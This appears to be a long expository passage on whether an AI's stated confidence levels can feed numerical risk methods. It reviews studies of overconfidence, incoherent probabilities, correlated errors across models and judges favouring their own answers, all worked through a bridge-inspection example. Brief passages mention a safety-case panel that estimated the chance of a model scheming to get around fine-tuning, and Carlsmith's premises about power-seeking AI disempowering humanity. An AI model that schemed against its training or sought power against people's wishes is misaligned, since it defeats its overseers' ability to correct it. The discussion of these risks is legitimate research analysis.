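| Intelligence tradecraft | A likelihood, usually in words | The likelihood, because "likely" stands for 55% to 80%. Readers could still check the sources and assumptions. |
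| Calibration against outcomes | A score that ranks true claims above false ones | The literal meaning of the score. If the ranking is poor too, only the average success rate is left. |

Bayesian networks and numerical assurance methods would be affected most if an AI's confidence levels could not be used as inputs. Researchers have tested the numbers models produce against outcomes, against each other, and against published probability tables.

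### Stated confidence and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents how likely a software repair was to succeed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs that change 107 lines of code on average. One agent attempted the repair, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished code. The second agent could not run the tests.

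| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

All three models were far too confident, and their rankings were not much better than guessing (50%). Seeing the finished code seemed to make the rankings slightly worse, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, though, this difference could be due to chance.

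A newer model was also far too confident on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question was unclear. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

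The estimates were still useful for choosing problems. A solved conjecture had a higher estimate than an unsolved one 71% of the time. But that figure depends on only nine successes, and they weren't all independent, because one argument settled two related conjectures and another settled three.

Models are much better calibrated on benchmark questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a calibration error of about 0.07 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.34 for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had the lowest error. Claude Opus 4.5's error was 0.14 on this benchmark and 0.37 when it judged finished repairs in the software study, so good calibration on questions is weak evidence of good calibration on long tasks. In a drafted analysis, each claim resembles a benchmark question, but the conclusion is more like the result of a long task.

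Models also use only a small part of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, and that reasoning models rarely give values in the middle. If an AI assigns roughly 90% to every claim, the product of those values depends mainly on how many claims it wrote.

### Six answers about one bridge

The chain-rule test, which needs no outcomes, compared three of an AI's answers. Suppose the bridge owner now asks for six probabilities, each in a separate conversation:

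- The bridge will pass its load limit within a year: 0.75.
- The bridge will not pass its load limit within a year: 0.35.
- The crack is growing at the stated rate: 0.7.
- The bridge will pass its limit if the crack is growing at that rate: 0.8.
- The bridge will pass its limit if the crack is not growing at that rate: 0.1.
- The crack is growing at that rate and the bridge will pass its limit: 0.65.

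Each answer looks reasonable alone. But the probability of the top claim depends on which answers the owner uses:

| Answers used | Calculation | Probability that the bridge passes its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The direct answer | None | 0.75 |
| The answer about the opposite | 1 − 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Growth and the two "if" answers | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.59 |
| The "and" answer, plus the case without such growth | 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.68 |

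An owner who closes lanes when the probability reaches 0.7 would close them based on the direct answer but not the other three. The arithmetic doesn't show which answer is right, but it can help the owner decide what to investigate. If 0.7 and 0.8 are correct, the direct answer of 0.75 requires a 0.63 chance that the bridge passes its limit even without the stated growth. The AI put that chance at 0.1. The owner could therefore ask an engineer whether something else, such as heavier trucks, threatens the bridge.

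Removing contradictions between an AI's confidence levels is easy, but it may not make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts the chance of a candidate winning by at least 1% at 0.40 and by at least 5% at 0.50. These can't both be right, because a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. Changing both numbers to 0.45 removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the change makes the first forecast worse, because it was already right.

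A GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search answered 1,587 questions. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the total was typically off by about 0.22. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A smaller model, trained to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise the forecasts, improved the score by 9.3% and reduced the contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, it improved the score by only 2.7%. An owner with contradictory numbers should therefore probably look at the reasoning behind them before averaging them.

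### How well current models obey the probability rules

The calculation that gave 0.59 for the bridge uses the law of total probability, under which the chance of an event is the average of its chances in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether seven current models follow this law. In one example, news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. In separate calls, the model estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one of the sources is careful, the chance of closure if that source is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless.

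The direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the results calculated from their own separate answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. The other five models had larger gaps. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, with an average of 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

Gaps were close to zero on simple problems that stated every probability, and largest when the evidence was in words and the claim required several linked subclaims to be true. On the latter problems, Haiku's average gap was equivalent to answering 50% one way and 69% the other. A drafted analysis usually resembles these problems more than the simple ones.

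Coherent answers can also be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from each other by 0.08 in log-odds but from the truth by 0.34, which is about 8 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. Some of that error comes from turning words such as "usually" into numbers, which an AI drafting a report from written sources also has to do.

For every model, answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of answers with small gaps, so the owner can treat a contradiction as a warning. But the calculated answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, so breaking a question into parts isn't a reliable way to correct the direct answer.

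Results on other rules are mixed. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never rated "A and B" as more probable than A, and the worst did so on 10% of items. Yet all five got the order wrong on 28% to 33% of items where a probability should rise or fall steadily with the size of a dose. The first mistake is well known in psychology, so training may have taught models to avoid it without making them coherent in general.

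*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities for a statement and its negation, which should add up to 1, were off by 0.12. King and colleagues used this model, among others, to score separate claims before multiplying the scores. Training a model to forecast doesn't necessarily reduce such errors. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that it made a small model more consistent on most checks but increased its negation errors by 46% on one measure.

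### Learning from new evidence

An AI that reads all the evidence and writes one number has to do the updating that software would do in a Bayesian network.

Reasoning models can give accurate confidence levels on problems that have an exact answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models' answers with the correct Bayesian answer in a guessing game and an artificial protein problem. After a few pieces of evidence, models without a reasoning mode gave answers far from the correct one, while modern reasoning models stayed close to it however much evidence they saw.

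In less tidy settings, models can update too much or too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that every model overreacted to new data. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that small models not trained to follow instructions underreacted. In the models for which they list results, beliefs moved only 30% to 48% as far as the models' own likelihoods implied. Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' theorem, but none had more than about 15 billion parameters. The researchers also measured the probabilities of pieces of text, not stated confidence. An owner therefore can't assume that an AI's numbers always move too much or always move too little.

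The order of the evidence can also affect a model's confidence, although Bayes' theorem gives the same final answer in any order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models judge a criminal case over several rounds. The probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told the model to use Bayesian updating. An AI might therefore become less confident after adding weak but genuine support at the end of a draft.

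The order of questions can change the final probabilities a model gives. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found this effect in a scenario about whether a man or a woman was the doctor, and it was larger for the models than for the people in the study.

### What the prompt asks the AI to look for

A prompt can reveal what answer its author expects. When Kaddour and colleagues told an agent to find bugs in a repair before estimating its chance of success, the average estimate was 13 to 15 percentage points lower than when they asked whether the repair was correct. All three models were still overconfident.

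In one case, an agent checking a one-line repair gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The agent looking for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the repair 25%. The repair failed. The bug-hunting agent had found a real defect, so its lower estimate was not just a response to the wording.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the prompt lowered the estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs (11 and 12 points), so it did not help the model tell them apart. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad repairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

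The bug-finding case shows that a change of purpose can move an estimate by more than 10 points, though looking for bugs isn't the same as knowing which conclusion the boss wants. In a bridge report, a shift that large could decide whether the lanes close. The owner should at least have the AI argue against the report's conclusion in a new conversation and compare the numbers.

### Probability tables written by a model

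A Bayesian network needs many probabilities that nobody has measured, and language models can supply them with little effort. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tests how good these probabilities are. For 80 published networks from fields such as medicine and finance, the researchers gave the models the arrows linking the variables and a description of each variable, then asked for the probability tables.

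Most models came closer to the published tables than a uniform guess, which gives every state the same probability. That is a low standard, because a uniform guess would give the bridge's sensor a 50% chance of being faulty. Asking about each state separately usually worked better than asking for a whole row at once. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, although the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

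The estimates were more useful as a starting point for data. The method treats them as a number of imaginary cases, α, and adds the real ones. If the model gives a state probability q, and that state occurs in c of n real cases, the combined estimate is:

(αq + c) ÷ (α + n)

Suppose an AI says that 10% of sensors of a certain type are faulty, and the owner counts this as ten imaginary sensors, one of them faulty. If 4 of 20 real sensors turn out to be faulty, the estimate becomes (1 + 4) ÷ (10 + 20), or about 17%. As the owner checks more real sensors, the AI's guess affects the estimate less.

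Across the 80 networks, combining a model's estimates with three real cases came closer to the published tables than using 30 real cases alone. With 10,000 cases, the data alone did best. The cases came from the published networks, so they were cleaner than most real records. The test also measured agreement with the published tables, which may be wrong. Nafar and colleagues recommend treating a model's probabilities only as initial estimates in safety-critical work.

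Artificial data can also make a guess look better supported than it is. In *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, 2026), AI personas fill in the network's probability tables, and the software averages their answers after dropping the extremes. It then generates artificial data from the resulting network and fits the tables to those data. This smooths the numbers but can't correct them, because the data come entirely from the personas' answers. Users can edit any row that looks wrong, and only this step can bring in outside knowledge.

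### Fifty copies of one expert

Barrett and colleagues used a similar panel to estimate probabilities for their safety case. It had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, which took on 40 expert roles, such as economist and policy analyst. In each round, every copy gave a probability and then saw a summary of the group's answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed less between rounds.

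The panel was first tested on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's users, partly because its estimates were less extreme. But cautious estimates can be well calibrated even if they are no higher for events that happen than for events that don't.

The panel then judged eight defeaters from a published safety case template. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the possibility that developers would be reluctant to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, the possibility that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the standard deviation of the estimates for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

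They count this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts, whose estimates can vary widely. It makes an assessment easier to audit, because an outsider can rerun the panel and get nearly the same number, but that number could still be wrong.

Suppose each copy's answer is 20 points too high on average, with a random variation of 15 points. Averaging 50 independent answers reduces the random variation to 15 ÷ √50, or about 2 points, but the average is still 20 points too high. Asking more copies makes the wrong answer more repeatable. The panel's rules add to this effect by showing everyone the group's answers, which encourages agreement, and by giving the most weight to an expert that never reconsiders.

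Potash found both kinds of error in current models by asking some questions in three different wordings. The answers from GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average. GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's persisted more across wordings, so averaging would leave much of them in place.

### Confidence in a single step

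The number an AI writes beside each step of an argument may not be the probability that the step is right, which is what a combination rule needs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that in long tasks it is often unclear whether a single step is correct, because many routes can succeed. It therefore defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far.

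Estimates of overall success that an agent gives after each step should never be multiplied. If an agent gives 0.8 after each of three steps, it still expects to succeed with probability 0.8. The product, 0.51, would count the chance of failure three times. The method of King and colleagues instead needs the probability that one particular claim is true. Anyone who prints "0.8" beside a step in a report has to specify which of the two probabilities it is.

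Some step scores measure similarity to other solutions rather than probability. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model solve the same problem many times, keep the solutions with the right final answer, and score each step by how closely it matches steps in those solutions. A second version of the method learns from such problems and can then score new solutions when the right answer isn't known.

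Using these scores to guide corrections raised the success rate by up to 13.5% compared with feedback on the answer alone, so they are useful for finding mistakes. But an unusual step can score low even if it is correct, and Liu and colleagues describe the score as a measure of reliability, not the model's probability of generating the step. Reviewers can use the scores to decide which steps to check first, but the scores can't be used in the product rule.

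### Recalibrated scores and ranges

Defenders of numerical methods can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it ranks claims well and someone has a record of outcomes for correcting it. In the study of open conjectures, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A reader could replace the model's numbers with about 24% for the first group and 7% for the second. That difference would help a mathematician decide which problems to try.

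Correction helps less when the original estimates rank answers poorly. For GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of finished repairs, Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the model still ranked a good repair above a bad one only 58% of the time. Most corrected estimates would therefore be close to the overall success rate of 35%, which is accurate on average but does little to show which repairs to trust. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) try to get more information by training a simple correction on signals from an agent's whole run instead of a single number.

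Correcting each number separately can also make contradictions worse. A correction for overconfidence might lower the probability of success from 0.7 to 0.35. The probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, but if the owner also applies the correction to the probability of failure, both numbers fall and their total drops below 1. In the forecasting test by Yuan and colleagues, Platt scaling increased violations of this rule by 28% and made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

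When there are few outcomes, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single corrected number. With 4 successes in 17, a standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 10% to 47%. For 5 in 70, it runs from 3% to 16%. The two ranges overlap, so even the difference between the groups is uncertain.

An analyst can use ranges in both Bayesian networks and assurance methods by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest values. Suppose checks on earlier reports suggest that claims an AI rates between 0.8 and 0.9 are right 60% to 80% of the time. The AI rated all three bridge claims in that range, and the conclusion requires all three to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is between 0.6³ and 0.8³, or 22% to 51%. Even 51% is below the owner's 70% threshold for closing lanes. If nobody knows how the claims depend on each other,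 the range is 0% to 80%, which includes the threshold, so the owner can no longer decide from the report whether to close lanes.

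## Whether claims written by one model count as separate support

Without knowing how the bridge's three claims depended on each other, the range for them was 0% to 80%, too wide to support a decision. An owner can narrow it by finding out what could make the claims wrong together. If one AI reads every source, it can misread them all in the same way, whereas one person's misreading needn't affect another person's work.

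Suppose the sensor log and an inspector's notes give lengths in millimeters, and the AI reads both as centimeters. It writes a claim from each, and the two claims agree. It then gives both high confidence because it checks them using the same mistaken units. The claims are not independent of each other, even though the documents are.

### One fault behind two claims

Suppose each document is evidence that the crack is growing, and each turns out to be worthless 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, both documents are worthless 1% of the time.

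Now suppose half of each line's failures come from a shared fault, such as the AI misreading the units. This fault occurs 5% of the time and makes both lines fail. If each line still fails 10% of the time overall, it must fail in 5.26% of the cases without the shared fault, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10. The probability that both fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526², or about 5.3%.

The same fault has the opposite effect on two claims that must both hold. If each has a probability of 0.9 and they are independent, both hold with probability 0.81. With the shared fault, the probability is 0.95 × 0.9474², or about 0.853.

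| | Independent failures | Shared 5% fault | Dependence unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines of support fail | 1% | 5.3% | 0–10% |
| At least one line stands | 99% | 94.7% | 90–100% |
| Two necessary claims both hold | 81% | 85.3% | 80–90% |

Ignoring a shared fault therefore overstates the confidence gained from corroboration and understates the probability that several claims all hold. A report usually involves both, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel. If a conclusion needs two claims with two lines of support each, treating all four lines as independent gives the conclusion a probability of 98.0%. If a single fault with a 5% chance of occurring can spoil all four lines, the correct figure is 94.5%. Adding more support from the same model hardly helps, because even ten lines would all fail together just over 5% of the time.

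### How often models make the same mistakes

The shared fault in this example gives the two lines' failures a correlation of 0.47. Researchers have measured such correlations by asking models questions with known answers.

Two answers from the same model tend to be wrong in the same way. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open-weight models to 529 questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models.

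Different models also often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

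More accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues found this even among models from different companies with different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

More recent models also show strong dependence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, compared with 5.3 times in the bridge example. The errors of five small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.20.

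This leaves a large panel with much less information than its size suggests. A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The 2.2 figure describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't mean any two of the nine could replace the panel.

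Agreement can be more reliable than this on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel was unanimous and wrong on only six of 198 science problems, and counts four of those as real shared errors. In those four, the models shared a convention, such as always giving a chemical's heat of formation per mole. A bridge report could contain similar mistakes if every model uses the same standard load.

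### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they added question difficulty to the comparison, much of the extra correlation in earlier datasets disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake shared by every model makes a question look hard. The errors seemed almost unrelated when they analyzed only OpenAI's models, but the correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

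Kohli's test measures difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, which avoids some of this circularity. The panel's accuracy was 72%, about 22 percentage points below what was predicted for independent judges, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap.

The cause matters less to the bridge owner than how often the models are wrong together. Suppose half of the claims are easy and the models never get them wrong, while each model gets 20% of the other half wrong. If the models' errors are independent on each claim, both will be wrong on 2% of all claims, twice the 1% the owner would get by multiplying their overall 10% error rates. To correct for this, the owner would have to know which claims are hard.

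### Models judging familiar answers

An AI that scores its own claims may also favor them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that this bias grows when a model repeatedly revises its own text, and that models better at recognizing their own writing favor it more.

Self-preference bias varies a lot between models. On one benchmark in *UDA* (2025), some models rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while others rated theirs up to 38% lower. An owner therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's scores.

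Hiding the author's name wouldn't solve the problem, because a judge can still approve a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. They also underrated more accurate models by marking correct answers as wrong.

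Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves, using nine judges and 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

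In an AI-drafted report, such a judge would give high scores to claims that rest on its own misconceptions, so its confidence would be least reliable for the claims the owner most needs to be warned about.

### Errors carried into later claims

A model's early errors can make its later work more error-prone in general, or the model can build directly on a false claim.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the general effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task in which models looked up numbers and kept a running total. The researchers put a chosen share of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, then checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The effect may therefore be minor in an analysis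 by a current reasoning model.

Reasoning doesn't remove a false premise. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six research agents on 100 tasks selected because agents tend to fail at them. The agents fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims. Among the five agents whose actions the researchers could assess, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on earlier false content.

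That low rate is reassuring about the agents' searches, but less so about their conclusions. If only one of a report's forty steps uses the wrong crack length, that is 2.5% of the steps, but the top claim has no support if that step is the one that projects when the bridge will pass its limit.

Splitting research among several agents does little to make their claims independent if one agent then handles all of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in final reports to the agents that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of these errors came from the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, although it had one of the lowest error rates.

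### Asking again, or asking another model

The easiest remedy is to score each claim in a separate call. This keeps one answer from influencing the next, and Fortuna and Bertalanič confirmed that the random variation between calls was independent. But thirty calls reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the model had been unbiased on each question. Letting copies of a model debate made their answers 93% less spread out but left the shared error almost unchanged, so the owner would see answers that agreed more but were hardly more accurate.

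The product rule of King and colleagues assumes that claims are independent. Separate calls can't ensure this, because every call uses the same estimating model and can repeat the same misreading of the agent's run.

A fresh session can at least remove the influence of the conversation that produced the draft. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents that the model had written. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that rises with errors found and falls with false alarms. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that score and the fresh session's could be due to chance.

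Using a different model for the second review can catch more errors. In a follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that two fresh Claude reviews caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%, still missing over 40%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

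A model from another family may still make the same mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of open-weight models on the same claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. How often two models err together also depends on each model's own error rate, so a checker that is more different but less accurate may not help.

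Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. At their average error rates of 8% and 34%, a pair with one of each would make about 3.6% of its judgments wrong together, compared with 4.8% for two leading models from different companies. But the mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of cases, against only 6% for the leading pair, so the owner would have to check more than five times as many disagreements to uncover a few more errors.

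Weaker models can also outvote the strongest one in a majority vote. On the Colombian law questions, 15 models voting together were right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the votes didn't show which one.

### New sources and traced claims

A second model reading the same sensor log can't find out that the sensor is broken. A second sensor can reveal that, but not that the AI misreads every log. To see what each remedy removes, suppose the shared 5% fault consists of a 3% chance that the sensor is bad and a separate 2% chance that the AI misreads the units. If each line still fails 10% of the time and s is the remaining chance of a shared fault, both lines fail with probability

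s + (0.1 − s)² ÷ (1 − s)

| What the owner changes | Shared fault that remains | Both lines fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5.3% |
| A different model reads the second line | 3% | 3.5% |
| The second line uses an independent source | 2% | 2.7% |
| Both | None | 1.0% |

These figures assume that a different model never makes the same mistake about units, so the last row is the best possible result. The evidence on correlated errors makes that assumption doubtful. A person who measures the crack and calculates its growth by hand would probably come closer to the best result than a second AI would.

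To tell whether sources are independent, the owner has to trace each claim to its origin and count claims that share a source as one. The owner also needs to check the citations. Zhan and colleagues found that 7% to 21% of the agents' claims cited a document that didn't support them, although another document the agent had found did. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, some final reports from MS-Agent cited the AI's own notes instead of the source documents. Two claims might then appear to have separate references when both lead to the same paragraph of notes.

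Even when every figure is correctly linked to its source, the links can miss a fault in how the AI reads. If it misreads units in twenty unrelated documents, the links will show twenty separate sources, even though the errors share one cause. The owner should therefore also record which model extracted each figure and have someone else re-extract a sample.

### Reporting a range

When the owner can't remove the dependence, the report can still give a range. Two lines that each fail 10% of the time both fail between 0% and 10% of the time. If the owner thinks the correlation lies between 0 and the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, the range narrows to 1% to 6%. The probability that two necessary claims both hold is then 81% to 86%. This narrower range assumes that the correlation found in judging tasks also applies to bridge reports.

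Correlations between pairs are not enough to work out how often three or more lines of evidence are all wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong together 12.5% of the time. But if the number of wrong models is always odd, all three are wrong 25% of the time, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong.

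Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in practice. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because the observed rate comes from only 17 problems, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The owner asks two models, separately, whether the crack is longer than 40 mm and whether it is 40 mm or shorter. Exactly one of these statements is true, so if both models accept both, they share an error. In one comparison using the models' ordinary answers, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on was false, depending on the dataset, and this test could prove errors in 2% to 11%. The test can't detect a shared error when the models' answers are consistent. For example,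 two models that misread the units could both accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### Where a shared model fits in the five approaches

A Bayesian network gives the 94.7% in the example if it has a node for whether the AI read the sources correctly, with an arrow from that node to each claim the AI wrote. A misreading can make every claim wrong at once, so the node can represent joint failures that pairwise correlations miss. The analyst still has to estimate how often such failures happen.

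In an assurance case, "the same model read both documents" is a defeater for any step that treats the documents as separate support. If the engineer can't refute it, Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious rule is to use only the stronger line. Confidence is then 90%, which is lower than the 94.7% the owner could claim if they knew the size of the fault, but much safer than claiming 99%.

An intelligence analyst can state the assumption that the AI interpreted the sources correctly and explain which judgments would change if it hadn't. Agreement among claims that share this assumption is no reason to raise confidence, as with the agencies' shared assumption about Iraq. The analyst can do this without estimating the AI's error, but the reader won't have a corrected likelihood.

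Having one AI read all the studies is not a separate reason to lower a grade under GRADE. The closest reason is risk of bias, but that concerns how researchers ran the studies. When there are separate routes to an answer, GRADE uses the higher grade, which avoids overstating how much they corroborate each other. The grade could still be too high if the AI misreads all the studies in the same direction, because this can hide disagreement that would have led reviewers to lower it.

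Calibration can correct for a shared fault that no one has identified, because the outcomes already reflect the fault. A new version of the model may have different faults, so the owner would then need a new record.

Shared faults also reduce the amount of information in that record. Suppose the owner has checked 20 claims in each of ten reports, and errors within a report have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for judges, the 200 outcomes contain about as much information as 42 independent ones. If the owner treats all 200 as independent, the calculated range for the AI's accuracy will be less than half as wide as it should be.

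## Whether the drafted argument is complete, and whether reviewers notice when it is not

Better records and separate sources can correct the probabilities an AI gives its claims, but they can't supply a necessary claim the AI left out. Suppose the bridge report leaves out that its conclusion also depends on the load limit in the owner's files, which has a 0.7 chance of being right. The probabilities of the three stated claims still multiply to 0.612, but including the fourth lowers the product to 0.43. A record of outcomes could lower the AI's confidence to allow for the gaps its reports usually have, but it wouldn't show which reports have them.

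A false link between claims can weaken the argument just as much. If another beam carries the load, the crack can be real and growing without bringing the bridge any closer to its limit. No combination rule would detect the false link from the confidences alone.

### How splitting a question changes the answer

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that AI systems will seek power against people's wishes and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Such a catastrophe would drastically reduce the value of humanity's future. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

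| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
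| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The original April 2021 report therefore put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen above 10%. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by 6 to 12 percentage points would double the product, as would raising only the fifth from 40% to 80%. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

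Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that how the argument was split didn't matter, because Carlsmith had tried to keep the two versions consistent. The shorter version should give the higher answer, since it requires less, but its exact product is lower, at 4.6%.

Some critics think long chains of required steps push estimates down. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver had listed six stages and given each a 50% chance. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

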